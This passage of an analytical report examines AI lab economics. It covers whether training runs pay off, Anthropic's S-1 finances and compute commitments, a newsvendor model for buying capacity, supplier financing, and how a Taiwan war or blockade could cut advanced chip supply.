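Every model earns back twice its cost, yet the company loses more each year until it stops increasing its spending. In general, a lab on this schedule loses money in any year when its spending grows by a larger multiple than the last model earned on its cost. The fourfold growth in the example is realistic. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that rate for Anthropic and threefold growth for OpenAI.

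The argument is sound as accounting, but the same table shows how much depends on the last model. If the $64 billion model contributed only $32 billion, the lab would lose $11 billion over the five years, even though each of its first three models earned twice its cost. A record of profitable models is therefore weak evidence that a run four times as large as any of them will be profitable.

The argument also depends on which costs the lab assigns to each model. Final runs are a minority of R&D compute spending, so almost any popular model will look profitable if the lab charges it only for its final run. The fair test is whether the contribution from all the lab's models covers all of its earlier R&D, including failed experiments and unreleased models.

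A short selling life weakens the case for a training run, since a model that returns twice its cost over twelve months only breaks even over six. It also makes the run's return harder to measure. Customers often stay with a company when it replaces one model with another, so the old model would have earned part of the new one's revenue. Crediting the new model with all of its sales therefore overstates what the run achieved.

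Falling prices are a more serious objection. Nicolas (2026), in *The moat is moot*, accepts the critics' claim that the price of any given level of capability falls about tenfold a year. Suppose the price of the model in the $2 billion example fell at a constant percentage rate to a tenth of its starting level over the year, while customers bought the same number of tokens. Its revenue would be about $2.35 billion rather than $6 billion. Serving those customers would cost $2.4 billion, so the model would contribute nothing towards its training cost.

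Real models do better than this because the cost of inference also falls, and many customers will pay more for the best model available than for last year's level of capability. Nicolas concludes that the critics are right about individual models but wrong about the labs, which can keep their prices up by staying ahead. That may be true, but it weakens Amodei's argument. If a lab has to release a better model every few months just to hold its prices, much of its training bill is a running cost that will not go away when growth slows. In the table above, the large profit in year five appears only because the lab stops training and customers keep buying the old model at the old price for a year.

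Sacra reports an estimate by Anthropic that its price cuts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, or about 3.5% of third-quarter revenue. A price falling tenfold a year would drop by 44% in a quarter, so Anthropic's average price was falling far more slowly than the price of a fixed level of capability.

### What Anthropic's accounts show

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company must file before selling shares to the public, came out on 26 October and gave investors their first detailed look at the company's finances. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports revenue of $16.286 billion and compute and infrastructure expense of $8.945 billion for the first half of 2026, up from $1.163 billion and $2.334 billion a year earlier.

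Most of the $80.7 billion net loss in Anthropic's filing came from a rise in the value of notes that investors could convert into shares, so it is a poor measure of whether training pays. The operating loss, which excludes that rise, was $693 million. With share-based pay and some other items also excluded, Anthropic had an operating profit of $1.62 billion, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). Income from its existing models therefore roughly covered the cost of developing new ones, even though its spending on compute was still growing fast.

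Anthropic tracks this with its revenue-to-compute ratio, which is revenue divided by spending on compute and infrastructure in the same period. An amendment filed on 2 November added third-quarter data. The table combines the figures from Tully and Sacra. Some quarterly amounts are the difference between two published totals.

| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
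| First half of 2025 | $1.2 billion | $2.3 billion | 0.50 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | $2.0 billion | about $3.0 billion | about 0.7 |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | about $3.4 billion | about 1.4 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 2.08 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 1.72 |

When the ratio of a company's revenue to its compute spending is above 1, revenue covers all its compute, including R&D. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent 58% of its revenue on compute in the third quarter, up from 48% in the second. Anthropic blamed the lower margin mainly on $5 billion of short-term compute, which costs more than capacity on long contracts. Price cuts played a smaller part, since adding back the $600 million of revenue lost to them would raise the third-quarter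 ratio only from 1.72 to 1.78.

Knowing how much of the compute served customers helps in applying the expected-value test. Press accounts disagree on the exact R&D figure. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of the first-half total went to R&D and that less than a third, by estimate, served customers. On that basis, the compute for serving customers cost less than $3 billion, which left over $13 billion of revenue, or more than 80%.

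That margin is far higher than the 60% in the invented example, and more than double Anthropic's gross margin of 40% in 2025, when Epoch AI estimated from press reports that the company spent $2.7 billion on inference and $4.1 billion on training. Such a large rise deserves some suspicion, because the 2026 figure covers only compute, while a gross margin may include other costs of serving customers, and because dividing shared chips between R&D and inference requires judgement. Still, the SemiAnalysis analysts whom 许 cites also put margins above 85% for tokens that labs sell to developers. They believe labs make much less on subscriptions. A $200 monthly plan can provide tokens worth $8,000 to $12,000 at developer prices, and labs lose money on it if subscribers use as little as 5% to 10% of their allowance on average.

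These figures allow a rough test of Amodei's argument. Anthropic spent about $7.4 billion on compute in 2025, including both R&D and inference. In the first half of 2026, it had over $13 billion left after paying for the compute that served customers. If we count 2025 compute as the cost of earning 2026 revenue, as Amodei suggests, that spending paid for itself within six months. Including staff and other costs would lengthen that period, and some of the models on sale in early 2026 must also have used 2026 compute. The totals also combine all models, so a few may never have earned back their cost. But for Anthropic in this period, the evidence supports the claim that earlier R&D was a good investment.

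The ratio is an average over everything the company does, so it doesn't show whether the next run will be worth its cost. That depends on how much the run would add. According to Forlini, the filing says that Anthropic is focused on continuing to improve the ratio, but it is a poor target to maximise because the quickest way to raise it would be to cut research. If Anthropic had halved its R&D compute in the first half of 2026, its ratio for the period would have risen from 1.8 to about 2.7. This would have had little effect on revenue in that period, but revenue the next year might have fallen sharply.

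Better data on how labs divide their compute would make such tests more reliable. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three measures that would help the public follow AI development.

### A floor for model development

Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, says the company protects a minimum amount of compute for model development so that research isn't cut too far.

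The accounts suggest why a lab would want such a floor. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned an average of more than $5 in revenue for each dollar it spent on compute for customers. A dollar spent on an experiment brings in nothing for months and may never bring in anything. When customers want more tokens than the lab can supply, a manager who compares the two uses week by week will keep moving chips from research to inference. Each move looks sensible, but together they would leave the company without a competitive model a year later. This explanation is an inference from the figures, and because the $5 is an average, the next dollar spent on inference might bring in much less.

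A floor on research compute changes the expected-value test. A proposed run that fits within the floor only has to be worth more than other research the lab could do with the same chips, such as more experiments or a different model. A run that exceeds the floor also has to be worth more than using the chips to serve customers. A lab could therefore approve one run and reject another with the same expected contribution, depending on how much of the protected compute was still free.

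The floor covers R&D as a whole, so it doesn't guarantee any particular run. The first-half accounts also don't show whether the floor ever changed a decision, since most of the compute was going to R&D anyway. It would matter more after a supply shock, when customers and researchers would compete for a fixed number of chips.

Anthropic may also have reasons to make a run that fails the financial test. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as saying that the company's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it can't. On that view, a model that speeds up research is valuable even if few customers buy it. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly, which could count for or against a run. Insiders largely control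 the decision, because a company controlled by the founders has 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder matters, according to the filing.

### How OpenAI and Google differ

Less is public about OpenAI's finances, and most of it concerns budgets. Epoch AI reports that the company committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. OpenAI's split between R&D and inference was roughly even in 2025, which gave inference a larger share than it had at Anthropic in early 2026. The OpenAI and Anthropic figures aren't strictly comparable, since one measures computing capacity and the other spending.

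These numbers don't show how OpenAI approves a run. But final runs took only about a tenth of its R&D compute spending in 2024, so the largest decision was probably the size of the annual R&D budget. Teams would then compete for shares of that budget, and a final run would need to be a better use of the chips than the experiments it displaced. If so, a lab could apply the expected-value test carefully to its whole research programme and only loosely to each run.

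Google can pay for training from its advertising, cloud and other businesses, so it doesn't need to persuade outside investors that a model will pay for itself. It can also count benefits that Anthropic can't. As Sacra points out, Google can build Gemini into Search, Android, Chrome and its office software. A model that protected 1% of sales in a business with $300 billion of yearly revenue would preserve $3 billion, even if no one paid for the model directly. A training run could therefore be worth its cost to Google even if a company selling only AI would reject it. Whether Google's managers calculate this way is a matter of inference.

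Even though Google has other income, using its own chips costs it the rent they could earn. Anthropic has committed to pay Google at least $121.3 billion for hosting, according to Sacra. When Google rents a chip to a competitor in such a deal, it has in effect judged that the rent is worth more than using the chip itself. SpaceX, which trains the Grok models, made a similar choice when it rented capacity to Anthropic at what SemiAnalysis analysts say was three to four times the market price.

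According to the analysts, SpaceX can take its chips back at 90 days' notice, but Google signed long leases on its TPUs without such a clause, which they say left it short of compute for its own work. SpaceX can therefore compare renting out its chips with training on them every few months, while Google can't reverse its decision on the chips it has leased out until the contracts end, even if a new run looks very promising.

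## How much compute should a lab commit to before it knows its revenue?

A lab must decide how much compute it will have in one or two years long before it knows which training runs it will want or what customers will pay for the results. Building or reserving a data centre takes one to two years, according to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026). The lab must also order chips well ahead, because memory makers have sold out and TSMC can't meet demand. A lab that orders too little has to turn customers away or pay a premium for whatever is left, while ordering too much may leave it owing rent on chips that earn nothing.

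Labs can rent capacity at the last minute, but mostly at small sites. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were both looking to rent sites of 20 to 30 megawatts, according to CNBC's sources, cited in ServerNews' *Anthropic и OpenAI переключились на аренду небольших ИИ ЦОД* (2026). A site that size holds roughly 10,000 to 15,000 chips. Over the previous year, both companies had signed deals for hundreds of megawatts or gigawatts.

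### The cone of uncertainty

Small differences in growth compound. If one forecast has revenue growing 10% a month and another 12%, the second is 24% higher after a year and 54% higher after two. The gap widens much faster when growth is faster and less certain. If a lab's revenue might double or quadruple each year, its high forecast is twice its low one after one year, four times after two and eight times after three.

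Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, called this widening range the "cone of uncertainty" in a May 2026 interview on the podcast Invest Like the Best (*Krishna Rao*). According to Sozai's summary of the interview, *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, the cone results from long lead times and exponential growth, and Rao spends 30% to 40% of his time on compute.

The range of possible revenue is wide even one year out. In *Anthropic, Amended*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) projected that Anthropic's revenue for the four quarters to September 2027 would be $193.6 billion if it kept growing at the pace of the third quarter of 2026, and $81.7 billion on a path where growth slows. A lab that needed half of its revenue for compute would want about $97 billion of capacity in the first case and $41 billion in the second.

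### Amodei's caution and OpenAI's case for buying more

In a February 2026 interview with Patel, Amodei explained why Anthropic didn't buy as much compute as its growth seemed to justify. Its revenue had grown about tenfold a year, to roughly $10 billion. Two more years at that rate would bring it to $1 trillion, so in theory Anthropic could commit to $1 trillion a year of compute. But if revenue were only $800 billion, Ma quotes him as saying, there would be "no hedge on Earth that could stop me from going bankrupt". He preferred to risk having too little compute to serve all of Anthropic's customers, and he accused unnamed rivals of spending without understanding the danger.

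The $800 billion example is extreme because it assumes that the lab plans to spend all of its forecast revenue on compute. A lab that planned to spend half would buy $500 billion of compute and still do well with $800 billion of revenue. But that lab would be $250 billion short in Amodei's other example, where revenue grows fivefold a year instead of tenfold and reaches only $250 billion after two years.

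In a post on X in November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that having too little computing power was both a likelier and a more serious risk to the company than having too much. He also said that OpenAI was considering selling spare capacity. In January 2026 its finance chief, Sarah Friar, supported his argument with company data showing that capacity had risen from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025, while annualised revenue had grown from $2 billion to over $20 billion. She believed that more compute would have brought in customers faster. The parallel growth is weak evidence for her claim, since a company whose sales are growing also buys more compute.

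Events in 2026 gave OpenAI's argument some support. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose 8.5-fold between the fourth quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, faster than the tenfold yearly pace Amodei had been afraid to rely on. The company ran short of compute, and about half of its third-quarter compute spending went to the expensive short-term contracts that lowered its margin. In a November survey by the research firm Futurum, cited by the analyst Nick Patience, 62% of companies using Claude said usage limits had slowed or blocked work in the previous 30 days, compared with 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Gemini.

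That doesn't prove Amodei was wrong in February, because a good decision, whether bold or cautious, can look wrong in hindsight. To judge the decision, we need to weigh the harm from each kind of error by its probability.

### The newsvendor rule

Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must order the day's papers before learning how many people will want one. Let c_u be the profit lost for each unit of capacity the lab turns out to lack, and c_o the loss on each unit that sits idle. Consider the last unit the lab might buy. If demand exceeds capacity, the unit earns c_u. If demand falls short, it loses c_o. The lab should keep buying until the two expected amounts are equal, which happens when:

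probability that demand falls short of capacity = c_u ÷ (c_u + c_o)

If each $1 unit of compute brings in $2 of revenue, a lab loses $1 of profit for each unit it is short and $1 for each unit that sits idle. The formula gives 1 ÷ (1 + 1), or 50%, so the lab should buy enough to meet its median demand forecast. If it can resell idle capacity at 60% of cost, it loses only $0.40 per idle unit. The formula then gives 1 ÷ (1 + 0.40), or 71%, so the lab should buy enough to meet demand in 71% of the cases it can foresee.

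A hypothetical lab's median forecast is that it will need $50 billion of compute the year after next. It sees a one-in-ten chance of needing less than $25 billion and a one-in-ten chance of needing more than $100 billion. The forecast follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

| Assumption | c_u | c_o | Percentile of forecast | Compute to buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 of revenue per $1 of compute, no resale | $1.00 | $1.00 | 50th | $50 billion |
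| The same, with resale at 60% of cost | $1.00 | $0.40 | 71st | $68 billion |
| $1.72 of revenue per $1 of compute, no resale | $0.72 | $1.00 | 42nd | $45 billion |
| $2 of revenue, no resale, but extra compute available later at a 50% premium | $0.50 | $1.00 | 33rd | $40 billion |

The $1.72 in the third row was Anthropic's revenue-to-compute ratio in the third quarter of 2026. The last row represents what Anthropic did that quarter. A lab that can fill a gap with short-term compute keeps the sale and only pays a premium, so it has less reason to commit early. If the premium reaches 100%, the lab makes nothing on the extra sales and its commitment is back at the median.

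The right value of c_u is debatable. The ratio of about $2 per dollar averages over all of a lab's compute, including research. Chips that serve customers bring in more, over $5 per dollar at Anthropic in early 2026. With that figure, the rule would recommend the 80th percentile. But the lab earns $5 only because it also pays for research, so the lower ratio suits a decision about the whole company's capacity. A shortage can also cost more than one year's profit if customers leave for good, or if the lab falls behind because it cut experiments. Altman in effect argues that c_u is large for these reasons and that c_o is small because someone else will always rent the chips.

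### How the risk of bankruptcy changes the answer

The rule assumes that losing $20 billion is exactly twice as bad as losing $10 billion, which is false if the larger loss destroys the company.

Suppose the lab in the example has $10 billion in reserve and would go bankrupt if it lost more, wiping out $200 billion of future value. If it buys $50 billion of compute and can't resell any of it, it fails when demand is below $20 billion. The probability of that is about 4.5%, so the expected cost of bankruptcy is about $9 billion. Buying $39 billion instead cuts the probability to 1.1%. The lab gives up about $1.9 billion of expected profit but saves $6.8 billion in expected bankruptcy costs. The risk of bankruptcy therefore lowers the best purchase from $50 billion to $39 billion, or from the 50th percentile of demand to roughly the 32nd.

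Being able to resell idle chips greatly limits how much the risk of bankruptcy reduces the best purchase. If the lab can recover 60% of the cost of idle chips, the same risk lowers the best purchase only from $68 billion to $63 billion. But resale prices and demand may fall together. If the lab loses its customers because AI spending has slumped, other labs will have spare chips too, and 60% may be far too optimistic.

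Similarly, a single bad year could not have bankrupted the lab if it had held $50 billion in reserve. Anthropic is now much better protected than it was in February. Mowshowitz estimates that it had $131 billion in cash in October, and its share sale in November raised about $81 billion more. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Anthropic expects to pay $69.8 billion under its commitments in the year to September 2027. That would be 85% of its revenue on the slower growth path and 36% at the third quarter's pace.

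Labs usually lose money on idle compute, but during a chip-supply shock they could resell it at a profit because other companies would pay extra. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance of a shock, unrelated to the lab's own demand, and the lab could resell spare compute at 120% of cost in a shock and 60% otherwise. The average loss on each dollar of idle compute then falls from $0.40 to $0.34. The lab should therefore buy up to the 75th percentile of its forecast demand, or about $72 billion of compute instead of $68 billion. The effect is small, and it disappears if the shock also prevents the supplier from delivering the chips the lab has reserved.

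### What Anthropic has committed to

Published totals for Anthropic's commitments differ by hundreds of billions of dollars because they count different things. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gives one total for cloud computing and another that includes leased chips. *За 11 месяцев Anthropic заключила соглашения на сумму $517 млрд* (ServerNews, 2026) cites The Information's count of deals, which was made before the S-1 came out.

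| Total | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $475 billion | Future purchases of cloud computing, at a minimum | Kahn |
| $517 billion | Deals for 14.8 gigawatts signed from October 2025 to early September 2026 | ServerNews |
| Up to $750 billion | Cloud purchases plus leases of chips | Kahn |
| About $800 billion | TPU and GPU contracts in the first filing | Downing |
| $895.4 billion | Commitments of every kind in the amended filing of 2 November | Cape Fear Advisors |

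Nearly all of the largest total is for compute and infrastructure. ServerNews' *Anthropic арендовала у Microsoft ИИ-мощности ещё на $4,3 млрд* (2026) lists Google ($121.3 billion), SpaceX ($120.5 billion) and Amazon ($110 billion) as the biggest cloud suppliers.

Some of these payments are more certain than others. Kahn reports that Anthropic owes much of the $475 billion on take-or-pay terms, but gives no exact share. Anthropic says in the amended filing that about $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion either depends on conditions, such as a supplier finding financing or a site, or can be terminated. A good part of that is for two smaller cloud companies, Lambda and Nscale. Anthropic can end a $34.9 billion contract with Lambda, which missed a deadline for securing a lease, and up to $44.6 billion with Nscale depends on financing that Nscale has yet to find, according to Patience.

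The SpaceX contract is also far less binding than its total suggests. Anthropic first rented SpaceX's Colossus 1 site for $1.25 billion a month (Constantin, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, June 2026). The two current agreements will together cost about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity. Either side can give 90 days' notice to end them, from January 2027 for one and March for the other. If Anthropic gave notice as early as possible, it would leave both by the end of May, having paid at most about $25 billion from October 2026 onwards instead of $120.5 billion.

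The $213.8 billion probably excludes SpaceX, because only $4.3 billion of it falls due by September 2027, far less than the SpaceX rent for that period. Subtracting the conditional contracts and the part of the SpaceX deal that Anthropic can exit leaves a firm commitment of roughly $590 billion.

Anthropic's customers have committed to spend much less with it than it has committed to spend on compute. Most of them pay for what they use and can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Kahn reports that in June 2026 Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion in contracted future revenue. The company has been offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year deals with a minimum spend, which would narrow the range of revenue it has to plan for.

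Anthropic also tries to delay the most expensive part of each commitment, the chips. Under an arrangement called Anthropic Direct, it secures space and power early and waits to commit to chips until it knows its needs better. For one group of Anthropic projects, developers borrowed about $10.6 billion per gigawatt for the data centres, while the chips to fill a gigawatt required over $30 billion. Reserving only the data centres would leave about three-quarters of the money uncommitted. This works only if chips are available when Anthropic wants them, so it offers little protection against a supply shock.

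### Borrowing through suppliers

Anthropic doesn't need cash up front for most of this hardware. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that investors led by Apollo-managed funds committed $34.5 billion to pay for more than one gigawatt of TPU systems. A company created for the purpose borrows the money, buys the systems and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, and Anthropic's rent repays them.

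Broadcom, which profits from sales of TPU systems, guarantees $30 billion of the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the systems sold, and must then cover the guaranteed lenders' remaining losses, up to a reported $29 billion. The largest guaranteed portion pays 5.75% interest. The $4.5 billion without a guarantee pays 8.5%, partly because its holders are also repaid last. Google provides similar support for five data centres that the cloud company Fluidstack will rent for Anthropic's use. Those data centres are financed with $15.2 billion of loans. Broadcom is also backing a $63 billion chip deal for Anthropic, as Dina reported in November.

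A separate agreement lets Anthropic postpone quarterly rent on leased equipment by giving Broadcom up to $42 billion of notes, which are promises to pay later. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the notes normally carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them while in breach of the agreement. Each quarter's interest is added to the debt. If Anthropic postponed $1 billion of rent for five years, it would owe $1.56 billion at the lower rate and $1.90 billion at the higher one.

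In the newsvendor rule's terms, the notes make idle compute more expensive but sudden bankruptcy less likely. A lab can borrow its way through a single bad year, but if demand never reaches its forecast, it will end up owing more than if it had paid in cash.

### Could financing limit compute?

Epoch AI concluded in August 2026 that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. Its main evidence was a building programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Lenders had provided or committed nearly $50 billion for the programme, and had lent some of that money without a guarantee. Epoch reasoned that if lenders would do that for a small company, they should finance much larger projects as revenue grows.

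Two months later, lenders were far less willing to lend. Hoffman (2026), in *The AI boom's next bottleneck is money, not chips*, described growing fear and exasperation among them. *市场终于发现，AI最大的瓶颈不是电，不是芯片，而是钱* (华尔街见闻, 2026) reports that on 14 October shares in the cloud company CoreWeave fell by more than 15%, and bonds it had issued in April traded below 80% of face value, yielding more than 15%. It also cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the largest cloud companies will spend $1.2 trillion on capital projects in 2027, more than the $1.1 trillion their operations will bring in, and will borrow over $400 billion.

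Parekh reports that borrowers worldwide took on $113 billion of AI-related debt in June but only $23 billion in September. The September figure is less certain, because a Goldman trader quoted by 华尔街见闻 complained of an enormous volume of bonds from cloud and chip companies that month. Parekh and the trader may be counting different borrowers. The rise in borrowing costs is clearer. Blakeley (2026) reports in *The AI boom is running out of credit* that yields on the safest data-centre bonds rose from under 5% at the start of the year to nearly 7% in November, and that bank analysts expect issuing them to become much harder at yields near 8%.

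This weakens Epoch AI's broader claim, though it doesn't overturn the conclusion for Anthropic itself, which raised about $81 billion from shareholders a month after the October scare. Epoch AI's case study covers a period when credit was easy, and many of Anthropic's suppliers can't raise money from shareholders as Anthropic did. In its amended filing, Anthropic warns that a supplier unable to borrow might deliver capacity late, raise the price or fail to deliver. In November Nvidia said it would support smaller cloud companies only once they had their own financing and working capacity, according to Patience. A lab with plenty of cash could still lose compute it had reserved because its supplier couldn't pay for the chips.

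### The chips Anthropic gave back

In late November 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis told institutional clients that Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s, according to *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026) in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 (Liberty Times). Reports that Anthropic was returning the chips seemed to suggest that it had bought too much compute. The H200 is an older Nvidia chip with the same peak speed as the H100. SpaceX was already offering the H200s to new tenants for early 2027 at about $5 an hour each, 23% below the market rate.

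The number of chips is small for Anthropic, equal to about 4% of the 1.2 million H100-equivalents it used in December 2025, and the company has added a lot of compute since. At the market rate of $6.53 an hour, the chips would rent for $2.9 billion a year, compared with about $37 billion for everything Anthropic will rent from SpaceX.

Giving up these chips also fits Anthropic's plan, as described to investors, to replace expensive short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as that arrived. Earlier in November, its executives told analysts that the SpaceX deal would not continue past mid-2027, according to IT之家's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026). Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, responded that Anthropic had told him it would very probably keep renting and wanted much more. Both companies have a stake in their accounts, since Anthropic gains from showing that its costs will fall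 and SpaceX from showing that its largest customer will stay.

Falling rents across the market are better evidence of a change. SpaceX cut its price for small clusters of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, roughly what its largest customers already paid. Parekh cited an index of actual rental deals in which rents had fallen from their recent peaks by 16% for the H200 and by 9% and 24% for two Blackwell models. Rents fell partly because of new supply. American rules had just blocked Chinese companies from using advanced chips in South-East Asian data centres, which should free some for American buyers. JPMorgan had also forecast that shipments of new AI chips would rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027.

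Rents had climbed so steeply in the autumn that even after the drop, the B200, one of the Blackwell models, cost 48% more to rent than in late August. A lab that had signed a long contract in the summer was still paying less than the market price, while one that had waited until early November was paying close to the peak price.

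## What could suddenly cut the supply of advanced chips?

Renting chips got cheaper in late November 2026, but labs still relied on a handful of factories, most of them in Taiwan, for new ones. A war over the island, a blockade, an earthquake or power failure, the loss of a material or a memory supplier, or a government ban could each interrupt supply. These events differ in how many chips they would cut off, how quickly, for how long and for which buyers.

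Every AI chip needs a logic die, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and packaging, so the scarcest of the three limits the number of finished chips:

finished chips = the smallest of (logic dies, HBM, packaging), each counted in chips' worth

Suppose the world can make enough logic dies for 10 million chips, enough HBM for 8 million and enough packaging for 12 million. It can produce only 8 million chips, because HBM is the limit. If a disaster halves packaging capacity, output falls to 6 million even though every fab and memory plant is still running, and new fabs elsewhere would not restore it.

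### War over Taiwan

In February 2026 Bloomberg Economics modelled five paths for relations between China and Taiwan over the next five years. It estimated how lost chips, disrupted trade and falling financial markets would affect economies in the first year. The table gives its results for the three paths that cause economic damage.

| Scenario | World GDP | US GDP | China's GDP | Output of advanced electronics |
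|---|---|---|---|---|
| War between the US and China | −9.6% | −6.6% | −11% | −75% outside China |
| Full blockade of Taiwan | −5.3% | −3.2% | −8.9% | −60% |
| Higher tension, no major crisis | −0.2% | −0.2% | −0.6% | – |

The other two paths are a continued status quo and a lasting peace that would bring a modest gain. Bloomberg Economics considers higher tension the most likely of the five.

The results rest on some strong assumptions. For simplicity, the war and the blockade each last a year, though Bloomberg Economics thinks a war might last only a few months and a blockade would probably end much sooner than a year. Factories that use chips cut their output in line with the fall in chip supply, because a car, for example, can't be sold with a crucial chip missing. In the war, the US and China stop trading with each other entirely, and China stops exporting the older kinds of chip it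 makes. Stockpiles could reduce the losses. If every industry that depends on chips stopped completely, rather than cutting output in line with chip supply, a war would cut world output by more than 15%.

Taiwan makes 62% of the world's most advanced logic chips, according to the same analysis, which uses 2024 capacity data. That figure understates the danger to AI labs because it includes processors for phones and computers, some of which come from Samsung and Intel. TSMC makes nearly all AI chips. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) wrote in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* that virtually all the chips behind leading AI models came from Taiwan.

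A war in Taiwan would stop chip deliveries almost at once. If only wafer production halted, chip shipments would be affected after about 16 weeks, but in a war the half-finished chips would be stuck on the island too. Missiles might damage the fabs, because military targets in Taiwan are close to industrial areas. Cyberattacks could also cut off the fabs' power, and engineers might not come to work.

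The chip shortage could last much longer than the fighting. New fabs reach full output slowly, so replacing destroyed ones would take roughly three to five years. Even if China captured the fabs undamaged, the US might extend its export controls to Taiwan, and China could refuse to supply American companies.

A war would also make it harder for labs to pay for whatever chips remained. Bloomberg Economics models a jump in financial uncertainty similar to the one after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and warns that the actual shock could be larger because investors have put so much money into AI.

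### What other countries could replace

TSMC's first fab in Arizona was making Nvidia's Blackwell chips in volume by July 2026. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* that the fab had begun to contribute to profits. But the fab uses a 4-nanometre process, one generation behind the one most new AI chips use, and its dies still need packaging in Taiwan.

TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity is all in Taiwan, and the company sends every chip it makes in the US to Taiwan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess* (2026). *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21* (Saleem, 2026) reports that this included some of the first American-made GB300s, a newer Blackwell model, which were flown there from Arizona. If Taiwan had become unreachable in late 2026, the Arizona fab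 could have kept making dies, but Nvidia would have had no established way to turn them into finished chips.

The table shows when the missing American plants should open.

| Site | What it will provide | Planned start |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC's second Arizona fab | 3-nanometre logic | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Amkor, Arizona | Packaging | Early 2028 |
| SK Hynix, Indiana | HBM packaging | Second half of 2028 |
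| TSMC's Arizona packaging plant | CoWoS | Before 2029 |

Companies would surely turn to other suppliers before then. Intel's newest Arizona fab can start more than 10,000 wafers a week on its most advanced process, though Intel doesn't expect the share of working chips to reach normal industry levels until early 2027. Intel also packages chips at scale in New Mexico, and Google has reportedly booked it to package more than 3 million TPUs in 2028. Samsung makes advanced logic chips in South Korea. But chips designed for TSMC's process would need a redesign, which usually takes a year or more, before Intel or Samsung could make them. Having Intel package the dies TSMC already makes in Arizona would probably be quicker.

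South Korea might not be able to help much in a war. Bloomberg Economics assumes that fighting would disrupt Korean and Japanese ports, and estimates that South Korea's GDP would fall by 23%. War would also disrupt the supply of memory, because Micron makes its HBM in Taiwan and Japan. The layered boards under the finished chips also come mainly from Taiwan and Japan.

Together, these limits suggest that if Taiwan's supply had been cut off in late 2026, other countries could have replaced less than a tenth of its AI chips in the first year. That number is a guess, since no one has tried to shift production to other countries in an emergency.

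Dependence on Taiwan will ease slowly. 张 (2026) reports in *台积电法说会* that TSMC plans to build 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next few years and five or six abroad, so about 70% of the new plants will be in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware expects the first AI chips that can stay in the US throughout production to arrive in 2028 or 2029. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think the US is unlikely to gain meaningful independence from Taiwan's chip industry before 2030. Both forecasts may be right, because the first such chips will be a small share of what American labs buy.

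### A blockade that leaves the factories intact

China could stop Taiwan's exports without invading. Bloomberg Economics describes a scenario in which China announces a new customs authority with the right to inspect everything that enters or leaves Taiwan. China's coast guard would stop ships, and planes would have to declare their cargo or land in China for inspection. Analysts often call this milder option a quarantine.

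A quarantine could be selective. AI chips are light and valuable enough to travel by air, so China could let phone processors through and hold back the chips bound for American data centres. It could also tighten or relax the rules from week to week, making it hard for a lab to know whether to cut its plans.

A full blockade of Taiwan would stop nearly all chip shipments from the island, and Bloomberg Economics expects inventories elsewhere to run out within weeks. The lasting damage depends on whether the fabs keep working. Taiwan gets 30% to 40% of its electricity from natural gas, which arrives by ship, and TSMC alone uses about 8% of the island's power. The packaging plants also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from South Korea.

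Suppose a blockade lasts three months. If the fabs have enough power and materials to keep running, logic dies pile up until the packaging plants can get memory again. New chips start to ship about eight weeks after the blockade ends, and buyers eventually receive most of what they missed. If the fabs shut down and their half-finished wafers spoil, three months of production is permanently lost. The first new chips ship 16 weeks after the blockade ends, so buyers wait almost seven months in all.

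A blockade would probably cut the chip supply for less time than a war would, because the chipmaking machines would survive. But it could turn into a war if the US tried to break it.

### Earthquakes and power failures

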